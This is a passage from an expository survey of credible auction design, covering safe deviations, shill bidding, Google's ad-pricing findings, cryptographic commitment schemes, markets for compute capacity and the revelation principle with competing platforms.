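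When bidders use software, what the platform learns therefore depends on who holds the bidder's limit. If a user's agent keeps the limit private and responds to each price as it comes, the platform learns only that the bidder is still in. If the agent gives the limit to a bidding tool run by the platform, the auction still looks like an ascending one, but the platform has the information it would get from sealed bids.

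The ascending auction's main drawback is that it is slow. Akbarpour and Li note that some internet advertising auctions must finish in milliseconds, which leaves too little time for many rounds of messages. Cryptography may solve this problem. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), auctions that reveal bids late over a public channel can have all the desired properties for some distributions of values.

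### A seller with a private cost

In Akbarpour and Li's model, everyone knows the seller's cost, so everyone can work out the seller's best reserve. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) drop that assumption in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, and the first-price auction is then no longer credible. The seller's cost may be private because, for instance, only a homeowner knows what keeping the house is worth to them, or an online seller has a private offer from elsewhere. The best reserve depends on this cost, so bidders cannot tell whether the reserve they hear is the best one.

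In their main example, each of two bidders has a value of 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. One optimal auction is a first-price auction with a reserve of 1 when the cost is 0 and a reserve of 2 when it is 0.7. At the lower reserve, bidders with value 1 bid 1 and bidders with value 2 bid 5/3. (A bid of 5/3 wins three quarters of the time and gains 1/3, for an expected gain of 1/4. Bidding 1 would win a quarter of the time and gain 1, which comes to the same.)

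Suppose the cost is 0. The seller approaches bidder 1 first, quotes the correct reserve of 1, and gets a bid of 5/3. No honest bid from bidder 2 can now improve on 5/3, so the seller tells bidder 2 that the reserve is 2, as if the cost were 0.7.

| Bidder 2's value | Seller's payoff with the true reserve | Seller's payoff with the false reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/3 | 5/3, from bidder 1 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 2, from bidder 2 |
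| Average | 5/3 | 11/6 |

Bidder 2 believes that the seller has a high cost, and bidder 1, if they lose, believes that an ordinary rival bid beat them. The seller benefits only if bidder 1 suspects nothing. A bidder who expects their bid to become the next person's reserve will bid less, and the seller then makes less profit than if it could have committed to its rules.

In this small example, the seller can easily fix the problem by setting a reserve of 2 for both costs, which earns just as much and leaves nothing to lie about. With a continuous range of costs and values, the best reserve varies with the cost. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller in an optimal first-price auction then has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1. If an earlier bid has beaten the reserve, the seller quotes the last bidder a higher reserve. If no earlier bid has beaten it, the seller quotes a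 lower one, since the last bidder doesn't know that the rivals have dropped out and will still bid as if facing all of them.

No other static auction does better. In a credible one, only winners can pay, because a seller with a high cost could otherwise collect payments from losing bidders and keep the item. By Akbarpour and Li's argument, winners must pay what they bid. Banchio and colleagues show that the set of permitted bids cannot depend on the seller's cost. If it did, the seller could take bids from everyone but the last bidder, then show that bidder whichever set was most likely to produce a bid above the best so far. The cost can affect only the seller's final decision about whether to refuse a winning bid that is too low. An optimal auction needs a reserve that varies with cost from the start, so no static auction can be both optimal and credible.

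The loss from this restriction can be small. Suppose two bidders have values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. A seller who could commit would set a reserve of 0.5 or 0.75, depending on its cost, and earn an average profit of about 0.266. A credible first-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.625 earns 0.246. Banchio and colleagues raise this to 0.263 by also allowing a bid of exactly 0.5, which the seller refuses when its cost is 0.5. A platform that needs a fast auction might accept a loss of about 1%, but it would have to know the distribution of values to choose which bids to permit.

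The ascending auction remains optimal and credible. A bidder's best strategy is still to stay in until the price reaches their value, whatever they believe about the seller's cost, so the earlier proof still applies. The seller also has less to gain from a false reserve. In a first-price auction, the seller cannot ask bidder 1 for more once bidder 1 has accepted a price, and so is tempted to use a false reserve to get a higher price from bidder 2. In an ascending auction, the seller does best to ask bidder 2 to beat bidder 1's current price and then let the two compete.

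The descending auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, loses its credibility because the seller can still profit from a falsely low reserve. The seller can't use one bidder's acceptance to raise another's reserve, since the acceptance ends the auction. Suppose the values and costs are as in the first example, the cost is 0.7, and everyone except the last bidder has declined to pay 2. Keeping the reserve at 2 gives the seller an expected profit of ½ × (2 − 0.7) = 0.65. If the seller instead claims to have a cost of 0, a last bidder with value 1 pays 1. One with value 2 pays at least 1.8 if there are enough bidders, because they expect stiff competition. The expected profit is then at least ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.8 − 0.7 = 0.7.

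A public announcement makes the first-price auction credible. If the seller must tell all bidders the reserve at the same time, before hearing from any of them, it cannot quote different reserves to different bidders. A public deadline at which all bids are due also works, even if the reserves are private, because the seller must quote them before seeing any bids. Banchio and colleagues point out that even the second-price auction becomes credible if the seller publishes every bid and every bidder's name afterwards and cannot invent bidders. The US and Canadian spectrum auctions publish this information. Other sellers may not want to, since losing bidders often prefer to keep their valuations private.

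A public reserve doesn't prevent side deals made before the announcement. In the first example, a seller with a cost of 0 could privately tell bidder 1, "If you bid 1.48, I will announce a reserve of 2, and if nobody meets it, I will sell to you at 1.48." A bidder with value 2 gains 0.26 on average from this deal and at most 0.25 from the honest auction. The seller expects 1.74 instead of 5/3. The deal harms the other bidder, who faces an inflated reserve. Banchio and colleagues show that the optimal ascending auction rules out such deals.

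### Fake bids

A seller who cannot misreport the bids can sometimes still place one, through a false account or an accomplice. Auctioneers call this shill bidding. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made, known as chandelier bids. eBay bans shill bidding, but Chen and colleagues estimated in a 2020 working paper that nearly 10% of bidders on eBay Motors were shills.

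Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024) ask in *Shill-Proof Auctions* which auction rules make it unprofitable for a seller to place fake bids through shills. They assume that shills can see every earlier move and that real bidders cannot tell who is a shill. An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which the seller, knowing only how values are distributed and what has happened so far, never gains on average from a fake bid. It is strongly shill-proof if this holds even for a seller who knows every bidder's value.

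The ascending auction with the best reserve is only weakly shill-proof. A seller who knows that the remaining bidder values the item at 10 can safely push the price from 6 to 9.50. The earlier argument that a fake bid risks losing the sale depended on the seller not knowing the bidder's value. A platform with a detailed record of a user's past purchases may be close to knowing it, so the ascending auction protects bidders less on platforms that have more data about them.

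Every optimal auction that is strongly shill-proof must charge winners what they bid. Among auctions where everyone sees every move, Komo and colleagues prove that only the descending auction with the best reserve is both optimal and strongly shill-proof. A fake bid there ends the auction at once and leaves the seller with the item and no money. In any other public format, a shill can pretend to be interested without ending the auction, which either raises the price others must beat or makes the competition look stronger. A sealed first-price auction also avoids the problem because nobody sees the fake bid, so nobody pays more because of it.

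In exchange for this protection, bidders in both of these formats have to bid strategically. The right bid depends on guesses about rivals, so an agent that submits its user's true value will overpay. Komo and colleagues also prove that no optimal auction in which each bidder moves only once can be both weakly shill-proof and strategy-proof. This generalises Akbarpour and Li's trilemma, because every credible optimal auction is weakly shill-proof.

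A strategy-proof auction can be faster than the ascending auction and still deter fake bids. Komo and colleagues propose raising the price to some level, then holding a sealed second-price auction among the remaining bidders. By then, few of them are likely to have values so far above the current price that a fake bid would be worth the risk. For some distributions of values, this takes a tiny fraction of the rounds that a full ascending auction does.

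Fake bids are a different problem when the marketplace wants each item to go to whoever values it most but its sellers want revenue. The marketplace then prefers no reserve price, and in an ascending auction the sellers will use shills to create one. Suppose a public auction always sells to the highest-value bidder and deters shills for every regular distribution of values with a given revenue-maximizing reserve. Komo and colleagues show that this auction must turn into a descending auction when all values are below that reserve. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney work roughly this way, starting at a middling price that rises if anyone bids and falls if nobody does.

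These results cover a single auction with independent values. In art auctions, one person's interest may persuade others that a painting is worth more, so chandelier bids can be profitable even when they exceed the best reserve price. A seller with many items may also use shills to drive up the first price and attract attention to the later sales. Komo and colleagues doubt that any auction design could fully remove that incentive.

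### Google's search advertising auctions

Akbarpour and Li cite a 2017 report in an advertising newsletter that some online ad sellers ran second-price auctions and raised the price floors after the bids came in. According to the newsletter, they could do this because neither the advertiser nor the website could see all the data. The US antitrust case over Google's search business documents a related practice on a much larger scale.

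In August 2024, a federal court held that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. The court found that Google charged "supracompetitive prices" for these ads, according to passages quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The court's later ruling on remedies, quoted in PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, describes how Google used "pricing knobs" to raise ad prices, mainly to increase its revenue and not because the ads had improved or rivals had changed their prices. Google raised prices in small steps to avoid a backlash from advertisers and "took pains" to make the increases "virtually imperceptible".

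These findings concern hidden changes to how an auction sets prices, not safe deviations, in which a platform announces one rule and applies another. They do not establish that Google invented bids or charged any advertiser more than its current rules allowed. Raising prices was not the legal violation either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) restated in December 2025 that Google broke the law by maintaining its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. A different federal court ruled against Google in April 2025 over the technology that sells display ads on websites, but that ruling was also about monopolisation, along with tying two products together.

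The theory of credible auctions assumes that bidders know the announced rules and can compare their own experience with them. An advertiser who doesn't know the pricing rule cannot make that comparison. The court in the Google search case addressed this by requiring Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, but it declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual queries. Advertisers can therefore learn that a rule has changed, but those whose prices depend on other bids still cannot check from the disclosure alone that Google applied the rule correctly.

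## Can cryptography, audits or separated roles replace trust in the platform?

In a sealed second-price auction, the platform can read the real bids and then invent a rival bid just below the highest. It could not do this if it had to commit to every bid, real or fake, before reading any of them. Cryptographic commitments can enforce this order without a trusted third party.

A commitment is a sealed value that its sender can open later but cannot change. The sender combines a message $m$, such as a bid, with a random number $r$ and publishes the result. To open the commitment, the sender reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can check that they give the published result. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, suggest Pedersen's scheme, in which the sender takes two public numbers $g$ and $h$ and publishes the remainder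 of $g^m h^r$ after division by a large prime.

In a toy example, let $g=2$, $h=3$ and the prime be 23. A bidder who commits to a bid of 5 with the random number 4 computes $2^5\times 3^4=2592$ and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 16. A bid of 6 with the random number 8 also gives 16, so the published number doesn't reveal which bid the bidder chose. The bidder could find this second pair and switch bids because the numbers are so small. If they were hundreds of digits long, finding such a pair would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible for ordinary computers.

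In an auction, the basic scheme lets a rival outbid another bidder without knowing their bid. A rival who sees 16 can multiply it by $2^2$ and publish the new remainder, 18, which is a commitment to a bid of 7, 2 more than the first bidder's. The rival can open this commitment once the first bidder opens theirs. Adding digital signatures prevents this attack.

### The deferred revelation auction

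Suppose bidders first commit to their bids and then open them, and the platform runs a second-price auction on the opened bids. If the platform had to open its fake bids too, it would not gain from them on average. It would have chosen them before seeing the other bids, so they would work like a reserve price, and an optimal auction already sets the best reserve price. But the auction must be able to finish when a bidder's connection drops, so it has to ignore bids that are never opened.

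A platform can profit from a fake bid if it can decide whether to open it after seeing the real bids. In an example from Ferreira and Weinberg, the only real bidder has a value of 1 or 2, with equal chance, and the reserve is 1. An honest platform earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the real bid. If the real bid is also 2, the platform opens the fake one, and the bidder wins the tie and pays 2. If the real bid is 1, the platform leaves the fake one closed and collects 1, so it earns 1.5 on average.

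Ferreira and Weinberg remove this gain with a fine. When bidders' values come from the same distribution, their deferred revelation auction works as follows:

1. Each bidder sends the platform a commitment to a bid, and the platform forwards every commitment to every bidder.
2. Each bidder opens their commitment, and the platform forwards the opened bids to everyone.
3. The highest opened bid wins if it beats the reserve. The winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.
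4. Anyone whose commitment stayed closed pays a fine to the winner. A deposit can secure the fine in advance.

With a fine of 1, a platform that leaves its fake bid closed earns 1 from the sale and pays 1 in fines. Cheating then earns it 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is no better than being honest. A fine of 0.5 would be too small, because cheating would still earn 1.25 on average. The fine goes to the winner because a platform that kept the fines would lose nothing by fining its own fake bidders.

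How large the fine must be depends on how likely very high values are. The relevant measure is how fast the virtual value, the quantity that determines the best reserve, rises with the bidder's value:

| Chance that a value exceeds $x$ | Slope of the virtual value | Sufficient fine per closed commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-x$ (uniform between 0 and 1) | 2 | the best reserve, ½ | credible |
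| $1/x^2$, for $x$ above 1 | ½ | 640 times the best reserve, with two commitments | honesty earns at least 90% of what the best undetectable cheating would |
| $1/x$, for $x$ above 1 | 0 | none | cheating can pay any multiple of honesty |

Whenever the slope is at least 1, the first result holds and the fine does not depend on the number of bidders. The 640 comes from a general formula in Ferreira and Weinberg's proof, so a smaller fine might also work, but the formula's fine grows with the number of commitments.

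In the last row, an honest platform facing one bidder earns 1. A dishonest one can commit to ten fake bids, the first at 100 times the fine and each later one at 100 times the one before. If the real bid is above any of the fakes, the platform opens those below it and leaves the rest closed. If the real bid is below all ten, the platform opens them all and makes no sale. Very high values are common enough for this strategy to earn at least 9.8 on average, and the platform seldom has to pay a fine.

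The deferred revelation auction gets around Akbarpour and Li's trilemma by being almost static, almost strategy-proof and almost credible. It takes two rounds instead of one. Honest bidding is a best response if the other bidders open their commitments, which is slightly weaker than a dominant strategy. The auction is credible only if the platform cannot break the cryptography. These departures from the three properties are small compared with the many rounds of an ascending auction.

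In this version, the platform relays all messages privately, so it can show different commitments to different bidders and finish with one bidder before approaching the next. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, prove that broadcasting the messages publicly, with a suitable fine, makes the auction fully credible whenever the slope stays above some positive number. This result covers the middle row of the table.

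### Proving that hidden rules were followed

Bidders in the deferred revelation auction know the rules. A platform may prefer to keep its rules secret, because a buyer who sees a reserve price may be able to work out the seller's costs. The traditional solution is to entrust the secret to a mediator, but the mediator can leak it. Goethe once gave his lawyer a secret reserve price for the right to publish a poem, and the lawyer told the publisher.

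*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) replaces the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. The platform first publishes a commitment to its rules, with a proof that they are incentive-compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. Participants then report their types. The platform announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules and the reports.

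In the simplest example, a seller commits to a secret price and a buyer then reports a value. If the price is no higher than the value, the seller opens the commitment and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the seller must prove that the price is higher than the value without revealing the price.

Suppose the possible prices run from 0 to 7, the price is 6 and the buyer reports 4. The seller has committed separately to each binary digit of the price, 110, by raising a public number, $g$ for a 0 and $h$ for a 1, to a secret random power. The seller needs to show that the price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. So the seller proves that it knows the power of $h$ behind the first commitment and behind at least one of the other two, without revealing which. The buyer learns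 only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

The same technique works for a second-price auction with a secret reserve. Canetti and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a platform can commit to any mechanism and run it this way. Honest participants need little more computing power than they would with public rules.

The final proof shows only that the outcome is correct for the reports submitted, not that every bidder is real. If the real bids are 10 and 6 and an accomplice of the platform bids 9.50, the proof will still confirm a price of 9.50. The basic protocol also makes the reports public, so it does not stop the platform from using them to set later prices.

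### Keeping the bids from the platform

Secure multi-party computation lets participants jointly compute the outcome from encrypted or scrambled data, so no mediator holds their reports. Danish farmers have traded sugar-beet allowances this way. A platform that never receives the reports cannot exploit them, although it may still learn something from who wins and what they pay.

Many of these protocols assume that most participants follow the instructions. Ferreira and Weinberg object that an online auctioneer could outnumber the honest bidders by creating thousands of fake ones. Participants can also quit halfway through, and few of the protocols finish in two rounds. Canetti and colleagues add that the extra messages give participants new ways to threaten one another, which can weaken a mechanism's incentives.

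Trusted hardware is a simpler option. The platform runs the auction in an isolated part of a processor, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

### Selling shared computing capacity

Lovén and colleagues apply these ideas to markets for computing and network capacity in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*. A company might run AI models on its own servers and also operate the marketplace where others buy time on them. The buyers compete for the same servers and links, so serving one may leave less for another. "Polymatroidal" refers to a mathematical description of such limits, in which a buyer adds less to the total that can be served as the group of other buyers grows.

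In one example, each of two buyers can use up to two units of a server's capacity, but the server has only three. They bid 10 and 5 per unit, so the first gets two units and the second gets one. Under VCG, the first buyer pays 5 because the second has lost a unit worth 5. If the platform pretends the second buyer bid 6, it can charge the first buyer 6. The allocation stays the same, and the first buyer sees nothing wrong.

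More generally, let $c_i(S)$ be the number of units that buyer $i$ can get after a group of buyers $S$ has been served. If buyers $i$ and $j$ are next to each other in the bid order and $S$ contains everyone ahead of them, the capacity they contest is

$$\gamma=c_i(S)-c_i(S\cup\{j\}).$$

In the example, the first buyer can get two units if served first and one if served after the second buyer, so $\gamma=2-1=1$. Raising $j$'s bid by $\delta$ raises $i$'s VCG payment by $\gamma\delta$, as long as the raised bid stays below $i$'s and within the range of plausible bids.

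The platform can do something similar in the revenue-maximising auction. Lovén and colleagues' version of the trilemma is that, when buyers share capacity, no static sealed-bid mechanism is at once revenue-optimal, strategy-proof and credible. The theorem requires some chance that two buyers really compete for the same capacity. If one buyer's value is always between 10 and 11 and the other's between 1 and 2, the optimal prices are fixed in advance and the platform has nothing to manipulate.

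Lovén and colleagues measured the possible gains by simulating two eight-node networks, one with 135 buyers and the other with 68. The revenue-optimal results below come from runs with half the usual capacity, because the reserve price otherwise left capacity unused.

| Deviation | Mechanism | Platform's gain, as a share of expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a real bid to raise a price | VCG | 0.003% to 0.011% |
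| Altering a real bid to raise a price | Revenue-optimal | 0.004% to 0.018% |
| Adding a phantom bid | VCG | 1.4% to 2.25% |
| Adding a phantom bid | Revenue-optimal | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Either | Pay-as-bid | 0 |

The first deviation, raising bids, earns little because the gaps between bids are small in a crowded market. The simulation raised each bid by half of the possible amount, so raising bids by the full amount would roughly double the gain. A phantom bid earns about a hundred times more because it can be placed just below the lowest winning bid, which raises the price for every winner competing for that capacity. Neither deviation reduced total welfare, since the same buyers got the capacity but paid more for it.

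These figures should not reassure users of smaller markets. In the two-bidder auction with bids of 10 and 6, the platform takes 35% of the value of the sale by charging 9.50 instead of 6. The platform's gains also depend on scarcity. When Lovén and colleagues simulated fewer buyers, capacity never ran out, and the platform seldom had a chance to raise a price by altering a bid.

### Public records and a neutral operator

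The paper's first remedy is to make the auction publicly checkable. In an ascending auction, buyers broadcast their demands, and the platform broadcasts its prices and authenticated figures for the available capacity, so anyone can recompute the result. In the simulations, these checks never rejected an honest auction and caught all six kinds of tampering every time. But without the check that each buyer was on a fixed list of registered participants, phantom bids passed every time, so the platform must not be able to add accomplices to that list.

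The deferred revelation auction is an alternative for some of these markets. Lovén and colleagues rely on *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025), which extends the auction to matroids. In these settings, each buyer is either served or not, and any group that can be served together can add someone from any larger such group. The auction is not credible beyond matroids, which rules it out for many markets where buyers want several units. Lovén and colleagues recommend public broadcast for markets that must clear within 200 milliseconds, and the blockchain version only for settling trades in batches.

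The second remedy removes the platform's reason to cheat. Buyers pay the server owners through an independent escrow service, and the platform receives only a fixed fee $\phi$ for each unit delivered. The remedy requires that the platform have no stake in the servers and no ties to any buyer, and that demand exceed capacity. If buyer $i$ receives $x_i$ units, the platform earns $\phi\sum_i x_i$. It cannot increase this amount by raising prices, because the fee is fixed, or by selling more units, because VCG already sells all the capacity.

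Now suppose the platform also receives a share $\lambda$ of what buyers pay. Its income becomes

$$\phi\sum_i x_i+\lambda\sum_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is buyer $i$'s payment. Inflating one payment by $\varepsilon$ earns the platform $\lambda\varepsilon$. Since buyers cannot detect this and the number of units sold stays the same, the platform has nothing to lose, and even a tiny share makes cheating profitable. A percentage commission has the same effect as an ownership stake.

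This result is less drastic in practice than it sounds, because the platform's gain shrinks in proportion to its stake. A platform with a 1% share keeps only 1% of any overcharge, so a small risk of exposure might be enough to deter it. The model leaves out that risk because it considers only deviations that no buyer can detect. A neutral platform also gives up interest on money it would otherwise hold and has to pay for an outside clearing service.

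Neither remedy stops a supplier from hiding capacity. Suppose a server can handle two tasks at no cost, and two buyers, each with one task, bid 10 and 6. If the supplier offers both slots, the buyers pay nothing under VCG, because neither displaces the other. If it claims to have only one slot, the higher bidder pays 6 and the other goes unserved. The public record would look the same as if the supplier really had only one slot.

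If the supplier's costs and maximum capacity are public, a different payment rule solves this problem. The supplier receives its costs plus the smallest profit the auction would have produced at any capacity between the reported one and the maximum. Reporting less capacity widens that range, which cannot raise the minimum. In the example, the supplier who claims to have one slot makes a profit of 0, the smaller of 6 and 0, and so gains nothing by lying. If costs are private, no mechanism can be efficient, strategy-proof and voluntary for everyone without an outside subsidy.

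### Checking the rules as well as their execution

One objection to all these tools is that a platform can correctly apply bad rules. Google raised its search ad prices by changing the auction rules, and proving that it applied the new rules correctly would not have reduced what advertisers paid.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish some properties of the rules. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a firm could prove to a regulator that its mechanism obeys the law without revealing trade secrets, as long as someone can state the legal requirement precisely. An auditor has to look at the rules directly to judge whether they respect the spirit of the law. A proof of incentive compatibility also does not show that the price is fair, because a seller can keep a monopoly price secret and still prove that buyers have no reason to lie.

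People are unlikely to read such proofs. Canetti and colleagues reply that web users already rely on encryption they don't understand, because independent experts audit the browser and a lock icon shows the connection is secure. They also think their framework is theoretically sound for AI agents. An agent could check the proof in every transaction and refuse to deal if it failed. Ordinary software could do that too, but an agent might also work out which guarantees its user needs, such as a proof that the price does not depend on past purchases. The platform would still have to agree to provide that proof, and the user would have to trust the software that checks it, which is harder if the platform also supplies the agent.

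## What changes when agents deal with several competing platforms?

In the proof of the revelation principle, the platform uses each participant's reported type to send the message that participant would have sent in the original mechanism. This message depends only on the participant's type when there is one platform, but with two it also depends on what the other platform offers. For example, a buyer who would accept a price of 80 may refuse it after seeing 60 elsewhere. If participant $i$ has type $t_i$ and platform 2 uses mechanism $\gamma_2$, the participant's message to platform 1 is $s_i(t_i,\gamma_2)$, which platform 1 cannot work out from a report of $t_i$ alone.

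Platform 1 could use a direct mechanism that assumes platform 2 offers its equilibrium terms. This reproduces the old outcome as long as platform 2 does offer those terms. But under the old mechanism, if platform 2 had changed its terms, participants would have changed their messages to platform 1, and the prospect of platform 1's response may have deterred platform 2 from making the change. The direct mechanism removes that response, so the old outcome may no longer be an equilibrium.

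Economists call a participant's knowledge of other offers market information. Peters (2014), in *Competing Mechanisms*, gives an example from Amazon, which offered a two-year warranty on a computer for $77.99. When Peters left the box unticked and went to the cart, Amazon offered a similar warranty for $56.99. Peters had declined the first offer because the pricing technique was familiar, so the choice revealed market information rather than how much Peters valued a warranty.

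### A price that depends on reports about a rival

Suppose two sellers offer the same online service, which costs them nothing to provide. Three buyers each want it once and value it at 10, and everyone knows this. Buyers see both sellers' offers and buy from the cheaper seller, choosing at random if the prices are equal. Each seller adopts the rule of charging 10 unless at least two buyers report that the other seller has abandoned this rule, in which case it charges 0.

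If both sellers keep to the rule, nobody reports anything, and each seller earns 15 on average. If one seller cuts its price to 9, the buyers report the cut, the other seller's price falls to 0, and the seller that cut its price sells nothing. Charging 10 is therefore an equilibrium, even though the sellers never communicate. A lone buyer cannot get a lower price by inventing a price cut, because two buyers must report a cut before a seller's price falls.

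Now suppose the sellers can ask only for values. An honest buyer answers 10 whatever the other seller charges, so neither seller can respond to the other's price cut. A seller who cuts from 10 to 9 wins all three buyers and earns 27 instead of 15. Undercutting is also profitable at lower prices, so competition drives the price to 0. Buyers could signal that the other seller has cut its price only by reporting a false value.

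The high price breaks down if all three buyers falsely report a price cut to both sellers. They then all get the service free, and none of them has a reason to back out. The sellers therefore rely on each buyer not expecting the others to lie.

Peters describes a real offer with a similar effect. The travel site CheapAir promised to refund customers the difference if a competitor cut the price of a flight they had already booked. This promise discourages competitors from cutting prices, because a cut would win them fewer customers.

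### Adding the rival's rules to the type

One way to restore the revelation principle is to have participants report the rival platform's rules along with their own values. But platform 2's rules may depend on what participants say about platform 1's rules, which may depend on what they say about platform 2's, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, proved that a single language can describe all such mechanisms. A participant's "universal type" consists of their ordinary type and a description of the rivals' mechanisms in this language. When platforms ask for universal types, truthful reporting can again reproduce any equilibrium outcome in Epstein and Peters's setting.

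The language describes a mechanism by the payoffs it could give the participant. In an illustration from Peters's survey, seller 1 has two possible mechanisms, P and Q, and wants to know which of X, Y and Z seller 2 is using. With numbers filled in, the buyer's payoffs might be:

| | Seller 2 uses X | Seller 2 uses Y | Seller 2 uses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 uses P | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Seller 1 uses Q | 4 | 10 | 6 |

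The buyer first reports the most they could get from any of seller 1's mechanisms, given the one seller 2 is using. The answer is 10 if seller 2 is using X or Y and 6 if it is using Z, which identifies Z. To separate X from Y, the buyer then reports the most they could get if seller 1 used only mechanisms that can yield a best payoff of 6. Only Q can, so the answer is 4 for X and 10 for Y. These questions are hypothetical, so the answers don't depend on what seller 1 actually offers, which removes the circularity.

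With more mechanisms, the questions can go on indefinitely. *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games* (Peters, 2011) calls enlarging the type "right, but unusable". The 1999 theorem also assumes that each participant ends up dealing with only one platform and that nobody randomises.

### Choosing from a menu

In the second repair, each platform offers the participant a menu to choose from instead of asking for a report. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows why this helps, using an example with two platforms and one participant who has no private information. Each platform can take action A, B or C. The payoffs below are for platform 1, platform 2 and the participant, in that order.

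| | Platform 2: A | Platform 2: B | Platform 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1: A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Platform 1: B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Platform 1: C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each platform offers a choice of B or C. The participant picks B from both, and everyone gets 1. If platform 2 offered only A, the participant would pick C from platform 1 and get 10, leaving platform 2 with −1. So the option of C deters platform 2 from offering A, even though nobody chooses C. In a direct mechanism, the participant has no type to report, so each platform commits to an action. If platform 1 committed to B, platform 2 would switch to A and get 2.

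Martimort and Stole proved that when several platforms face one participant, menus can reproduce every equilibrium outcome, whatever messages the original mechanisms used. Peters independently published a similar theorem in 2001. To turn a mechanism into a menu, the platform lists every outcome, including lotteries, that some message would have produced. The participant still chooses after seeing all the offers, so a platform that changes its terms faces the same response as it would have under the original mechanisms.

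This works because a lone participant's message determines what the platform does. With several participants, the effect of one person's message depends on what the others send, so the mechanism no longer amounts to a list that each can choose from. In the pricing example, no buyer can select the price of 0 on their own.

Even with one participant, the theorem does not determine which unused options a menu needs or what the participant will pick. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) propose asking the participant for their type and the contracts they are choosing on the other platforms. This avoids the endless regress because the participant describes only those contracts, not the rules that produced them. The method misses some equilibria in which an indifferent participant randomises or lets rejected offers affect their choice, but Pavan and Calzolari doubt that these matter much in practice.

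### Too many equilibria

The pricing rule in the three-buyer example is a simple version of a method that Yamashita proposed in 2010 for markets with at least three participants. Each participant recommends a direct mechanism to each platform, and the platform follows the recommendation if at most one participant disagrees. No participant can change the result alone, so the participants can jointly punish a platform that departs from the expected terms.

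Such methods make many outcomes possible. According to a theorem in Peters's survey, competition can support any outcome that a central mediator could achieve with voluntary participation, provided there are at least seven players and contracts can respond to one another in suitable ways. The revelation principle therefore still describes what could happen in such a market, but the possible outcomes range from efficient trade to a cartel, and the theorem gives no basis for predicting which will occur.

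High prices are harder to sustain if it costs buyers something to pass on market information. *Can Mechanism Designers Exploit Buyers' Market Information* (Peters, 2016) models this with a simple message, in which a buyer revisits a seller's website and the seller recognises them from a browser cookie. The sellers all charge a high price but cut it to zero if two or more buyers return.

A buyer who notices that one seller has undercut the others benefits from returning only if exactly one other buyer does. If no others return, the visit has no effect, and if two or more do, the price falls anyway. If each of the other $n-1$ buyers returns with probability $q$, the chance that exactly one does is

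$$(n-1)q(1-q)^{n-2},$$

which in a large market is at most about $1/e$, or 37%. Since a buyer can gain no more than their value for the item, nobody will return if doing so costs more than 37% of the highest value any buyer has. Above that cost, only the competitive price survives. Below it, higher prices are possible within limits, though the competitive price remains an equilibrium too. In the high-price equilibrium no seller undercuts and no buyer returns, so the sellers' records would show no sign of the threat that keeps prices up.

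### Telling participants different things

In the mechanisms described so far, every participant sees the same rules. Attar and colleagues let a platform send each participant a private signal about how it will respond to participants' messages. The platform commits in advance to the whole scheme, including the odds of each signal. In their setting, private signals can benefit a platform that has competitors, but not one that operates alone.

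One benefit is a higher guaranteed payoff. In their first example, demand is equally likely to be low or high, and each of two platforms chooses a low or a high setting. Platform 2 gets 5 if platform 1's setting matches demand and 6 if it does not, and platform 1 loses whatever platform 2 gains. Three participants, here called Ann, Bob and Cy, all have the same payoffs. Ann and Bob know demand, but Cy does not.

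| Platform 1's setting | Platform 2's setting | Platform 2 gets | Each participant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches demand | Matches demand | 5 | 8 |
| Matches demand | Misses demand | 5 | 1 |
| Misses demand | Either | 6 | 4.5 |

If platform 2 cannot send private signals, platform 1 can hold platform 2's payoff to 5 by checking Ann's and Bob's reports against each other. Suppose instead that platform 2 picks its setting at random and tells only Ann. When Ann learns that platform 2 has missed demand, she wants platform 1 to miss too, because she would then get 4.5 instead of 1. Platform 2 also wants platform 1 to miss. To hold platform 2 to 5, platform 1 would have to ignore Ann and rely on Bob, since Cy knows nothing about demand.

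But platform 2 can make Bob unreliable as well. If it chooses the low setting 60% of the time and demand is high, Bob expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 from a match by platform 1 and 4.5 from a miss, so he will mislead platform 1. Attar and colleagues prove that platform 2 can guarantee itself at least 5⅙ in this way, whatever mechanism platform 1 uses. Platform 2 must not reveal its setting to Bob, because if he also knew it, platform 1 could again check the two reports against each other.

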